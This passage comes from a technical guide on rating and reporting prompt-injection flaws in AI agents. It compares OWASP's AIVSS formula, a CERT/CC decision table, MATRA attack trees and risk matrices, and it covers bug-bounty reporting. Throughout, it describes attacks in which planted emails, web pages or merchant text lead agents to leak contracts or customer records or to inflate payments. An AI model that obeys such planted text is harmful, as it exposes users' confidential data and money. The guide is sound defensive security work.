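These values add up to 6. The value for tools is the most doubtful, because an agent that can write to anyone and open any web address does not have tight limits.

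### The formula

The factors determine how far the score moves from the CVSS base towards 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor sum ÷ 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier depends on whether anyone has made the attack work, and the mitigation factor on how well the safeguards hold.

| | Value | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | 1.00 | Attackers are already exploiting the flaw |
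| | 0.97 (default) | A working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists |
| | 0.50 | The flaw is only theoretical |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 (default) | Safeguards are absent or ineffective |
| | 0.83 | Safeguards are incomplete, unreliable or untested against realistic attacks |
| | 0.67 | Safeguards are effective, validated and consistently enforced |

OWASP rates a working exploit almost as high as a real attack because prompt injections are usually written in ordinary language, and attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. An assessor who has made the agent leak a contract even once in testing has a working exploit, so 0.97 is the right value for the mailbox.

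The formula accepts only CVSS version 4.0 scores. The two published scores for EchoLeak, for example, use version 3.1, so an assessor would have to rescore that flaw under version 4.0.

Suppose the mailbox flaw has a version 4.0 base score of 7.0. The agent's abilities add:

(10 − 7.0) × 0.6 × 0.97 = 1.746

Without mitigation, the score is 8.746, which rounds to 8.7 (High). Partial mitigation reduces it to 7.3, which is still High, and strong mitigation reduces it to 8.746 × 0.67 = 5.860, or 5.9 (Medium).

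The choice of mitigation factor can therefore move this score by almost three points, while all ten agent factors together add less than two. It can also be hard to choose the right factor. Anthropic's probes stopped only some of the desktop attacks on Opus 4.8, which is partial mitigation at best. Auto mode had no failures in the browser test of Opus 5, but the assessor must still decide whether that test is enough to call auto mode validated.

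### OWASP's example of a small flaw with a high score

In OWASP's example of goal manipulation, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running online assistant. The assistant starts giving inaccurate answers, and the monitoring system does not detect this. The CVSS base score is only 2.1 (Low).

OWASP gives the assistant a 1 for natural language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, and 0.5 for autonomy. The other three factors are 0, so the sum is 6.5:

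2.1 + (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.081

The flaw's rating rises from Low to High, with a score of 7.1. OWASP concludes that most of the risk comes from how the agent is set up, and recommends limiting its autonomy, tools and memory instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw.

The rating depends on a questionable value for self-modification, though. OWASP gives it a 1 because the assistant updates its own goal, but OWASP's definitions require a 1 to go to an agent that can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that can change its own prompts or settings gets 0.5, which would make the score 6.7 and the rating Medium.

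The base score may also be too low. OWASP rates user interaction as active because the attacker has to talk to the assistant, but FIRST's definition of that metric excludes the attacker's own actions. Without that error, the base score would be higher and need less amplification.

A score of 7.1 may be right for the assistant, but it is high for a flaw that produces only wrong answers. Microsoft's scale lists no severity rating for attacks that only influence a model's output.

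### Why so many scores are high

OWASP works through ten examples. Their base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three rated Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Their final scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. OWASP uses the default multipliers throughout, so the examples don't show how mitigation would affect the scores.

The pattern follows from the formula. For the unmitigated mailbox agent, with a factor sum of 6 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, it simplifies to:

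AIVSS = 5.82 + 0.418 × CVSS

Any flaw in this agent for which a working exploit exists scores at least 5.8, however little harm it does. If the supplier's advertising slogan has a CVSS base score of 2.0, its AIVSS score is 6.7. The slogan and the stolen contract are five points apart in CVSS but only about two in AIVSS.

A flaw with a working exploit scores at least 7.0, which is High, if its factor sum is about 7.2 or more. Factors move in steps of half a point, so the practical threshold is 7.5. Seven of OWASP's ten examples reach it, so they would be rated at least High whatever their base scores.

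OWASP says that AIVSS can change the order in which a team should fix flaws, and it can when the flaws affect different agents. But if two flaws affect the same agent and the assessor uses the same factors and multipliers for both, the flaw with the higher CVSS score will always have an AIVSS score at least as high as the other's, so the ten factors don't help the team decide which to fix first.

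To change that, the assessor has to adjust the factors for each flaw, as OWASP does in its worked examples. In one about a compromised software library, natural language gets 0 because it plays no part in the attack. But the definitions in the table above describe the agent as a whole, so another assessor could reasonably use one set of values for every flaw. In the mailbox example, the slogan attack needs no tools, no memory, and no freedom to act beyond writing the summary. Setting those three factors to 0 lowers its score from 6.7 to 4.7. The contract theft doesn't need memory either, but setting that factor to 0 lowers its score only from 8.7 to 8.5.

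Non-determinism can push the score in the wrong direction. An agent that obeys planted text unpredictably gets a higher value than one that obeys it every time, although the second is easier to exploit. Unpredictable behavior does make an agent harder to test and control, but the formula has no input for attack success rate to offset the higher value.

Strong mitigation limits every score to 6.7, so even a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting cannot be rated High. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor for the final score, yet the mailbox flaw has a CVSS score of 7.0 and a final score of 5.9 with mitigation.

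The same safeguard can also lower the score more than once. If the harness requires approval for every message to a new address, the assessor might mark user interaction as active in CVSS, reduce the autonomy factor and choose a lower mitigation factor. It is safer to account for the product's built-in safeguards in the CVSS score and the agent factors, and to use the mitigation factor only for protections not already counted there.

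### OWASP's replies

OWASP's document already addresses some of these criticisms. It says that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank findings but don't measure the distance between them. OWASP therefore advises assessors not to average scores and to treat two scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal. It advises them to act on a difference that crosses a boundary, such as that between 6.8 and 7.2.

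This advice about decimals is sensible, but it makes the crowding more of a problem, because seven of OWASP's ten examples tie for the highest rating if all Critical findings count as equal. It also makes the boundary at 7.0 more important, and a half-point change in one factor was enough to move the goal-manipulation example across it. The formula itself also subtracts and multiplies CVSS scores, which makes sense only if the distances between them are meaningful.

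OWASP also says that the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, is provisional. Its designers agreed on the number and plan to adjust it when organizations report how well their mitigations work. The designers didn't go lower because no safeguard can fully anticipate how an agent will behave.

OWASP borrows its severity bands from CVSS, but warns that scores on the two scales are not directly comparable. A company that ranks both kinds of score in one list would tend to place agent flaws above ordinary software flaws with the same base score. OWASP makes recording the base score, factor sum and multipliers optional. A report on the mailbox flaw should include them all, since a reader who sees only 5.9 cannot tell that the unmitigated score was 8.7.

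### A decision table instead of a formula

OWASP is also working on a version of SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), the decision-tree method, for AI agents, and intends teams to use the two together. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is an unfinished draft of such a table. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws.

The draft has three inputs:

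| Input | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | None; public proof of concept; active |
| The agent's level | Copilot: tightly limited, with human oversight; specialist: considerable autonomy in one area; prime mover: broad autonomy, can direct other systems |
| Impact on the organization | Contained: one user's data or a non-critical system; significant: a major business function; critical: the whole organization or public safety |

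Each of the 27 combinations leads to one of four outcomes for when to act: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. "Scheduled" means fixing the flaw during the next regular maintenance, and "out-of-cycle" means fixing it sooner.

The mailbox flaw has a public proof of concept even if the assessor has not published the successful email, because CERT/CC also counts flaws whose method of exploitation is well known, as it is for indirect prompt injection. The agent is a specialist because it acts without approval but only in the mailbox, file store and browser. If losing the contract would cause moderate financial damage, the impact is significant and the outcome is **out-of-cycle**.

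The next table shows how the outcome would change for the same agent.

| Exploitation | Contained | Significant | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public proof of concept | Scheduled | **Out-of-cycle** | Out-of-cycle |
| Active | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |

Unlike a score of 8.7, this result is easy to trace to a particular judgement. If the company decides that losing the contract would have a negligible effect on its business, the fix can wait for regular maintenance. If attackers start using the flaw, the company should act at once.

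But raters can still disagree about the inputs. "Contained" requires that the harm be limited to a single user's data and that the effect on the business be negligible. An attack on one user's mailbox meets the first condition, but it fails the second if the mailbox holds a contract worth millions.

The table also depends much more on the agent and its surroundings than on the particular flaw. CERT/CC defines the third input by the systems and data that the agent can affect. Under a literal reading, the slogan attack and the stolen contract get the same urgency because they involve the same agent. An assessor can avoid this by judging what each flaw has actually let the attacker do.

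Like OWASP's formula, the draft tends towards urgent results. Nineteen of its 27 combinations lead to out-of-cycle or immediate action, and only one leads to defer. It also has no separate input for safeguards, so they can affect the result only indirectly. For instance, if constant human approval meant that the agent counted as a copilot instead of a specialist, the result for the mailbox flaw would change to scheduled.

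### AIVSS in a study of AI payments

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) uses AIVSS to rank threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The protocol lets a shopping agent pay on a user's behalf within the limits of a signed authorization, called a mandate. The signature protects the mandate from later changes, but text can still mislead the agent while it prepares the mandate.

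In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and the agent drafts a mandate with the higher limit. The user approves the mandate after reading the merchant's explanation, and the merchant charges $80.

The researchers identified 48 threats and scored each one for every system design in which it could occur. Eight threats reached the High band in at least one design. The researchers used the scores to decide where to put most of their effort. They built attacks for all eight High threats and used the others mainly to complete the catalogue and test their security scanner.

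Although the study appeared in August 2026, it used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which has a different formula. Version 0.5 averages the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplies the result by the threat multiplier and the mitigation factor. The choice of version greatly affects the scores. The last column below shows the results of putting the study's values into the version 0.8 formula. They are approximate because the two versions don't use exactly the same ten factors.

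| Threat | CVSS | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text before the user signs | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Reusing a mandate, one agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Reusing a mandate, several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 (Medium) | 9.4 (Critical) |

Under version 0.5, a factor sum lower than the CVSS score lowers the result, so mandate reuse drops from nearly Critical to Medium. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 would get only 4.9 in a system with none of the ten agent features. Version 0.8 fixes this but bunches scores near the top of the scale. If Aviv and colleagues had used it, mandate reuse would have been among the threats they considered most serious.

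They did avoid one of the weaknesses described above by scoring the factors separately for each threat. Non-determinism counted only if a language model's decision helped the attack succeed, and self-modification counted only if the agent could change its own code, prompt, settings or policy while running.

The study also provides some evidence that different people can apply the scale consistently. Eight experts from universities and industry each rated 15 threats, choosing the CVSS values and agent factors from which the researchers calculated the scores. In 111 of 120 ratings, the score fell in the same severity band as the original rater's.

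That is good agreement, but the bands are wide, so two raters can disagree on several factors and still end up in the same band. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98.

The result may not carry over to version 0.8. In version 0.5, a half-point disagreement on one factor always changes an unmitigated score by about 0.24 when a working exploit exists. In version 0.8, the same disagreement changes the score by 0.05 for a flaw with a base score of 9.0, but by 0.38 for one with a base score of 2.1. Raters would therefore find it easier to agree on scores for severe flaws, and harder to agree on scores for minor flaws in powerful agents, which AIVSS raises most.

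## Combining severity and likelihood into a risk rating

The mailbox flaw has the same CVSS base score whether the agent works in one mailbox or 10,000, even though more contracts leak when it works in more mailboxes. To rate the risk, the assessor also needs facts about the deployment, and an attack test supplies only some of them.

### What an attack test leaves out

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* splits likelihood into the chance that someone starts an attack and the chance that the attack then does harm. An attack success rate (ASR) is evidence only about the second. The assessor still has to estimate how many attackers will try, how often the agent will read what they write, and how soon anyone would notice a leak.

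The answers depend on what NIST calls a *predisposing condition*, a feature of an organisation or system that makes an attack, once begun, more or less likely to do harm. For example, if a mailbox accepts mail only from colleagues, the supplier's email never arrives. A security team that notices the first leaks can prevent others by deleting the email from every inbox where an agent has not yet read it, but it cannot recover the contracts already sent.

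Exposure, meaning how often outsiders' text reaches the agent, is hard to estimate. Some of the best public evidence concerns web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. (The 15,300 mentioned earlier includes finds from two other search services.) Site operators had written about four-fifths of the 12,075 on their own sites. Visitors, who are closest to the supplier in the mailbox example, had written only 220, in places such as comments. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models reading plain text.

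Google ran a similar scan and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. The few attempts to steal data were crude, but detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Both scans began with a search for known phrases, so they would miss unusual wording. Neither covered email, so a company estimating its mailboxes' exposure will learn more from its own mail logs.

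### MATRA and the OpenClaw case

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method that starts from the harm and works back to the attack. The paper applies this method to a developer who runs an online booking service alone and uses the open-source agent OpenClaw as an assistant. The agent can run commands, browse the web, query the live customer database and answer support emails. The developer instructs it through the messaging app Telegram.

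The assessor first maps how data moves through the system and lists its assets. For each asset, the system's owner then rates the harm to the business from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as Low, Moderate or High. The assessor uses these ratings to derive impact scenarios, each naming an asset and a concrete harm. OpenClaw had seven assets and nine impact scenarios, eight of them with High impact.

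For each scenario, the assessor draws an attack tree, a diagram that breaks the harm into objectives the attacker must achieve and lists the routes to each, called attack vectors. In the scenario closest to the mailbox example, a malicious customer tries to steal other customers' personal data. The customer has to redirect the agent and get the records out. A support email with hidden instructions can redirect the agent. To get the records out, the agent could run a command that contacts the attacker's server, send an email, or include an image in its Telegram reply with the records in the image's address, which the app loads automatically.

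The assessor then rates the likelihood of each vector in two parts. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector requires. The customer has low capability, so the fit is High for a vector that needs little skill, Moderate for one that needs more and Low for one that needs an expert. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector works despite the existing controls. A lookup table combines the two.

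Van hamme and colleagues use a weakest-link rule to combine the likelihoods of individual vectors into one for the whole scenario. They take the highest likelihood within each objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest route, and then take the lowest of those values, because the attacker must achieve every objective. The table shows the rule applied to the stolen customer data.

| | Default set-up | Commands run in a container without network access | Container, plus approved email recipients and cleaned-up replies |
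|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the agent | High | High | High |
| Getting the records out, by the easiest route | High | High | Low |
| Scenario likelihood | High | High | Low |
| Business impact | High | High | High |
| Risk | Very High (9) | Very High (9) | Moderate (3) |

The container blocks only the command that contacts a server. Email and Telegram run outside it, so the attacker still has two easy routes and the rating stays the same. The rating falls only when the developer restricts who can receive email and removes addresses that carry data from the agent's replies. Redirecting the agent remains as easy as before because it still has to read customers' emails.

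Two other scenarios concern the database. In one, a competitor plants text on a web page that leads the agent to run an enormous query and take the booking service down. Limits on query time, cost and connections reduce that risk from 9 to 3. In the other, which involves no attacker, the developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and it cancels the paid ones as well. A read-only database account reduces this risk from 6 to 3, but the agent then can't cancel the unpaid bookings either. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change before the database saves it, which would cost more but still let the agent cancel bookings.

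The 6 for the accident looks high. The owner rated accidental damage to the database as Moderate and deliberate damage as High, and MATRA gives each scenario the highest rating from any source. Using the owner's rating for accidental damage would give a result of 4, which is Moderate.

All these likelihoods are expert judgements. Van hamme and colleagues suggest that data from attack tests could improve them, and an ASR fits most naturally into the residual success likelihood. They also warn that the weakest-link rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact, and recommend considering the whole set of routes as well as applying the rule. The rule can also overestimate risk. If two necessary steps each work half the time, independently, both work a quarter of the time, but the rule gives the scenario the likelihood of a single step.

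The lookup table for vectors has a related weakness, because it combines a Moderate capability fit and a High residual likelihood into a High rating. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* criticises a similar table in the NIST guide that inspired MATRA. In that table, a moderately likely attack that almost always succeeds produces a High likelihood of loss, even though losses can't be more frequent than attacks. A footnote in NIST's guide says that its likelihoods are scores and not strict probabilities, but the FAIR Institute, which promotes a rival method, replies that this doesn't excuse the contradiction. The criticism applies less directly to MATRA, because capability fit is not an attack frequency. Still, if a vector needs both a capable attacker and a gap in the controls, it can't be more likely than either.

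### Multiplying likelihood by impact

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani et al., 2026) uses a simpler method to compare four protocols that connect agents to tools or to one another. It grades the likelihood and impact of each of twelve weaknesses from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two grades. MATRA's final step uses the same three-by-three grid with different labels.

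| Likelihood | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (3) | 3: Medium / Moderate | 6: High / High | 9: High / Very High |
| Medium (2) | 2: Low / Low | 4: Medium / Moderate | 6: High / High |
| Low (1) | 1: Low / Very Low | 2: Low / Low | 3: Medium / Moderate |

*The first label in each cell comes from Anbiaee and colleagues, the second from Van hamme and colleagues.*

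Anbiaee and colleagues say that the product is used only to find the right cell and has no meaning as a number. Such grades are ordinal, like AIVSS scores. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes the numbers as placeholders for labels. Replacing "high" and "moderate" with 3 and 2 makes it seem reasonable to multiply them, even though multiplying the words would make no sense.

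When an assessor multiplies likelihood by impact, the ranking of flaws can depend on the numbers chosen for the grades. If low, medium and high are 1, 2 and 3, a flaw with medium likelihood and medium impact scores 4, ahead of one with low likelihood and high impact, which scores 3. If the same grades are 1, 3 and 10, the scores become 9 and 10 and the order reverses. STRIDE-AI has the same problem because it multiplies two grades from 1 to 5.

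The grid also gives the same score to situations that call for different responses. Suppose the supplier's advertising slogan appears in most summaries but does almost no harm, so its likelihood is 3 and its impact is 1. A contract leak that is very unlikely in a particular company but would be disastrous has a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 3. Both score 3, or Medium. Fixing the slogan problem can wait for the next update, but the company may want to remove the agent's access to its contracts today.

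A risk matrix sometimes ranks risks in the wrong order. Krisper gives the example of one machine that spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. A matrix from a US military standard rates the first as Medium and the second as High, but the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

### The mailbox flaw in two deployments

Actual quantities avoid this problem when the assessor can estimate them. The numbers that follow are invented. The supplier sends one email to 10,000 customers of the same mailbox agent, each agent reads it once, and the ASR is 2%:

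10,000 mailboxes × 1 email read × 2% = 200 expected leaks

The second deployment has the same model, harness and planted sentence, but it is a single internal mailbox closed to outside mail. The email can get in only if a colleague forwards it, which has a 1% chance of happening in a year. That gives 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 expected leaks a year, or one every 5,000 years.

To use the grid, the assessor needs a rule for turning these figures into grades. Suppose the developer rates likelihood as low for fewer than one expected leak a year, medium for one to 50, and high for more than 50. The impact of losing a contract is high throughout, and the supplier sends the email once a year.

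| Deployment or change | Expected leaks a year | Likelihood | Anbiaee and colleagues' label | Van hamme and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 mailboxes open to outside mail | 200 | High | High (9) | Very High (9) |
| The same, with ASR halved to 1% | 100 | High | High (9) | Very High (9) |
| The same, with a confirmation that users wrongly approve one time in ten | 20 | Medium | High (6) | High (6) |
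| The same, without permission to send mail, but with open web access | Up to 200 | High | High (9) | Very High (9) |
| The same, without permission to send mail or open outside addresses | Almost none | Low | Medium (3) | Moderate (3) |
| One internal mailbox | 0.0002 | Low | Medium (3) | Moderate (3) |

Removing the send permission reduces the risk most, but only if the developer also stops the agent from opening outside web addresses. Otherwise the agent can still leak the contract through a web address, much as OpenClaw could still leak customer records through Telegram after the container had blocked commands. If the web route works as often as email did, the risk is unchanged. The agent needs neither route to write the summary the user asked for, so closing both does not affect the user.

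The benefit of a confirmation depends on the users. If they approve everything, the expected number of leaks returns to 200. With careful users, confirmations would reduce expected leaks tenfold, but Anbiaee and colleagues' label would not show this because it would still be High. The table also assumes that the harness, not the model, decides when to ask, and that the same check covers web addresses.

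Halving the ASR leaves both labels unchanged here. If the starting figure had been 80 leaks instead of 200, halving it to 40 would have lowered the likelihood to medium and Van hamme and colleagues' label from Very High to High, but Anbiaee and colleagues' label would have stayed High. The supplier can also cancel the improvement by sending a second email. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker needs only one to succeed. In this example, such a filter would cut the expected leaks from 200 to two, a large gain for the customers as a group. But if the attempts are independent, the supplier would still have an 86% chance of getting at least one contract. The filter would therefore greatly hinder an attacker who wants a particular company's contract but barely hinder one who will take any company's.

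The estimate of 200 leaks is also uncertain. If the 2% comes from one leak in 50 test runs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. Across 10,000 mailboxes, that is between five and more than 1,000 expected leaks, before allowing for uncertainty about exposure. More test runs would narrow the range for this email, but would not reduce the uncertainty about how many emails the supplier sends.

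At the other end, the internal mailbox gets the same rating as a deployment with 0.9 expected leaks a year, which is 4,500 times the mailbox's figure. Krisper calls this range compression. In this grid, a flaw with high impact cannot be rated below Medium, however rarely anyone could exploit it. This makes the rating a poor guide to which deployments are safe, though some organisations may prefer the caution.

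### From a rating to a release decision

A risk rating helps a team decide whether to release only if someone has already set the acceptable level of risk. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) recommends recording the likelihood and impact of each scenario in a risk register, and gives examples of risk appetite and risk tolerance, which set out how much risk an organisation will take. Without such a limit, a team under pressure to ship can always decide that a High rating is acceptable for that release.

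Mozilla's *likelihood indicators* tie the decision to individual controls. A control has a High indicator if operating without it will probably cause harm within a year, and only low-impact services should operate without it. A control with a Maximum indicator is required. By the High standard, an agent with access to confidential contracts should not be deployed without a restriction on where it can send data, because it is not a low-impact service.

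*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) offers a wider choice of responses. In its example of an agent that makes phone calls, it matches four levels of risk to four responses: let the agent call, reduce the risk, choose a service with enough insurance, or give up the call. Insurance is the weakest of these for the mailbox, because it may compensate the company but cannot make a leaked contract confidential again.

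The developer and the customer can reasonably reach different decisions about the same flaw. Each of the 10,000 customers faces a 2% chance of losing a contract because of this email, and some might accept that for a useful assistant, but the developer can expect about 200 of them to lose one. A developer that rates the risk for a typical customer will therefore understate the consequences of its release.

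The decision should also name the configuration it covers. Based on the figures above, the developer could release an agent that only summarises, with sending and outside web access switched off. A version that replies to suppliers needs a separate decision, based on how well users handle confirmations. At the original 2%, releasing that version to 100 mailboxes first would limit the expected damage from one email to two leaks. It would also show how often outside text reaches the agent. A trial without attacks would tell the developer less about attackers, who may not bother with such a small target.

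Any later change to the model, its permissions or its exposure can make the rating wrong. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection isn't a problem one solves and moves on from. At release, a developer can list the events that will trigger a new rating, such as a new tool, a new way for outsiders to reach the agent or the first attack on a customer.

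### One number or several

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) multiplies likelihood by impact to give each threat in a healthcare case a single number, which sets the order in which threats are addressed. It rates an injection that directly alters a treatment suggestion as more likely than one that must hijack several components. The practical argument for a single number is strong, because whoever decides what engineers fix first may have to compare a prompt injection with a database flaw and an expired certificate.

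Adding more factors makes a single number harder to interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to score hazards from 1 to 64. A hazard that is easy to detect scores lower. Krisper objects to a similar factor in an older engineering method, because detecting a hazard does not make it less harmful. In the mailbox example, detection belongs in the estimate of how many leaks occur. If the security team stops the email after 1,000 mailboxes, the expected number of leaks falls from 200 to 20, but each of those 20 companies still loses its contract.

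*AgentCanary* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, separates how an attack gets in from the harm it does. An injection in a web page and a poisoned add-on may both damage the user's files, and a score for the damage alone would not show which entry point to fix. The benchmark describes test results and does not estimate exposure, so it supports reporting entry point and harm separately but does not show how to make a deployment decision.

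Krisper would give up the grid. He recommends estimating a range for each quantity, simulating many combinations, and plotting the chance that losses exceed any given amount. This preserves the uncertainty that a label hides. But hardly anyone has good figures for how many attackers will target a mailbox agent, and a simulation built on guesses can look more precise than it is. Van hamme and colleagues chose coarse grades partly to limit this subjectivity.

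The two sides are less opposed than they seem, because an assessor who reports the parts can always work out a label from them, while a reader given only the label can't recover the parts. For the mailbox, the assessor can report the CVSS score with its vector, the ASR of one in 50 emails with its confidence interval, the assumed 10,000 mailboxes, and the resulting rating. A customer with a single internal mailbox can replace the 10,000 with its own exposure and work out a different rating from the same test.

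## Reporting a finding to the developer

The assessor now knows what the planted sentence can do, but only the developer can change the model or the harness. If the assessor simply reports that the agent leaked a contract, an engineer will probably send the agent a hostile email, get a correct summary back and close the case.

### What the report has to contain

On 20 October, Microsoft (2026) began classifying reports to its bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for finding flaws, as Complete or Not Complete. A Complete report gives the type of flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the affected product and version, the conditions an attacker needs, and the impact. It also includes a technical analysis, with the root cause as far as the researcher can establish it, and a proof of concept, which is a demonstration of the flaw that works reliably and contains nothing unnecessary. Microsoft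 judges completeness on the first submission and rates severity separately. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* set the standard award for a Critical flaw at $5,000 with a Complete report and $500 without one.

Besides the product's name, a report on a computer-use agent should give the model and harness versions, the reasoning mode, the screen size, the permissions, the safeguards in force and the date of the test. A change to any of these can change the result. For example, most of the successful INFUSE attacks failed in other harnesses.

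The report should also include the threat model, because the developer may dispute it. For example, an engineer who knows the attacker can only send email can check whether the product's mail filter would have stopped the message.

The assessor should report every run, including the failures, and say how many wordings they tried before one succeeded. If the assessor tried 200 emails and picked the one that did best, part of its success was luck. New runs of the chosen email give a fairer success rate.

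The report should list observed harm and inferred harm under separate headings. In the mailbox test, the assessor observed one invented contract arrive at an outside address on a test server. The assessor can only infer that the same email would work on a real customer's contract, or that the agent would send any other file. For both inferences, the developer may have evidence that the assessor lacks.

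The severity vector should come with a reason for each disputed value. Microsoft doesn't require a suggested fix, but the sample report in its *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* (Microsoft Security Response Center) offers one in a sentence. The sample also puts the expected result next to the observed one. This works well for an agent because a reader who knows that the agent should have sent nothing can see at once what went wrong.

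### Why an agent's failure is hard to reproduce

With ordinary software, the same input in the same state usually produces the same fault, so an engineer can usually see it by following the steps once or twice. But if an email works one time in fifty, an engineer who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no leak, and needs 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the true rate is near the bottom of the test's confidence interval, about 0.05%, the same 95% chance takes roughly 6,000 tries.

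The test conditions also change. The developer can update the model, the system prompt or a classifier on its own servers without the researcher knowing. Web pages change, inboxes fill up, and a different window size puts the hostile text in a different part of the screenshot. A saved virtual machine preserves the desktop but not the remote model.

Minimizing the proof of concept is also harder. A researcher with a crashing program can delete a line and see whether it still crashes. Deleting one sentence from the supplier's email and then seeing no leak in 50 runs shows very little, because the original email would also produce no leak in 50 runs 36% of the time. It is easier to simplify the surroundings first, by removing unrelated messages and starting with the hostile email open. The report should then give the success rate both in this simplified setup and from the full inbox.

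Identifiers help the developer find the attack in its own records. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* asks researchers for the conversation ID of the session in which the attack worked. With that ID, engineers may be able to inspect the original failure even if they can't reproduce it.

### Replaying the record of a run

*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further. It describes software that diagnoses a finished run from its record, without running the agent again. Anyone with the same record can therefore recompute the diagnosis, despite the model's randomness.

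An add-on inside the agent's software first logs events such as incoming text, tool calls and results. Each call shares an identifier with its result, and a call without a result counts only as attempted, not completed. AgentTriage then selects the latest completed action that could affect security and follows recorded links back to the input behind it. It compares the action with a policy written before the run, using fixed rules rather than a language model. Every claim in the diagnosis must cite the events that support it, and if a required event is missing, the outcome is "insufficient trace".

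For the mailbox, such a record could prove that the message carrying the contract was sent. Proving that the supplier's email caused it to be sent requires more evidence. In the paper's main example, an open-source agent called Goose writes a forbidden file with the exact name and contents specified in the request. Goose's log had no explicit link between the words of the request and the values in the write, so AgentTriage left that influence unverified. The assessor can solve this problem by having the planted sentence name an address that appears nowhere else in the mailbox. If the contract arrives there, the agent must have taken the address from that sentence.

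Ying and colleagues collected complete records from 159 runs of five open-source agent systems. On a separate set of 120 cases, every main part of the diagnosis and its evidence matched the human reference 85.8% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a language model that judged the same records. The two human annotators themselves disagreed on at least one point in 17.5% of the cases they labelled.

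AgentTriage's published rule is to diagnose the latest completed action, which is a weakness for injection reports. If the mailbox agent sends the contract and then saves its summary to a file, the diagnosis would cover the saved file and leave out the leak. An assessor would have to examine each outgoing message separately. AgentTriage also can't recover an event that the add-on didn't log, and an outsider testing a closed commercial product usually can't install the add-on, so the developer would have to build in the logging and share the record.

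### Four routes to the developer

Contracted testing before release gives the assessor the most access and the developer the most time. In one public case, OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to ChatGPT agent, its computer-use product of July 2025. The centre found two security flaws that looked useless on their own because other protections stood in the way. Its testers combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had signed in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

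The UK AI Security Institute worked on a different problem, the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. It had access to internal material such as the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, which led to engineering fixes and retrained classifiers. The account of both projects comes mainly from OpenAI and the institutes, so it is better evidence that findings can reach engineers quickly than that the fixes kept working.

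A bug bounty is open to people who have no contract with the developer. It offers payment and usually some legal protection to those who accept the developer's rules on which findings qualify and when they can be published. In coordinated disclosure, which doesn't depend on payment, the researcher tells the developer privately, gives it time to respond, and publishes later, ideally on a date both have agreed on.

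Publishing a finding immediately alerts every user and every attacker at the same time. The case for it is strongest when attackers are already using the flaw, or when the developer has ignored repeated private reports and users can protect themselves by changing a setting.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI accept

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that may not count as conventional security flaws. Microsoft's Copilot bounty covers problems closer to conventional security flaws.

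| | Microsoft's Copilot bounty | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Consumer Copilot on the web, in Edge and Windows, in mobile apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram | Agents, including Browser and ChatGPT Agent; also leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and weaknesses in account integrity |
| Required impact | Severity of Critical, Important or Moderate; an injection must affect someone besides the attacker | A harmful action or a leak of the user's sensitive data; for other harmful acts by an agent, "plausible and material harm" |
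| Reproducibility | Works on the latest, fully patched version; no minimum rate | Works at least 50% of the time |
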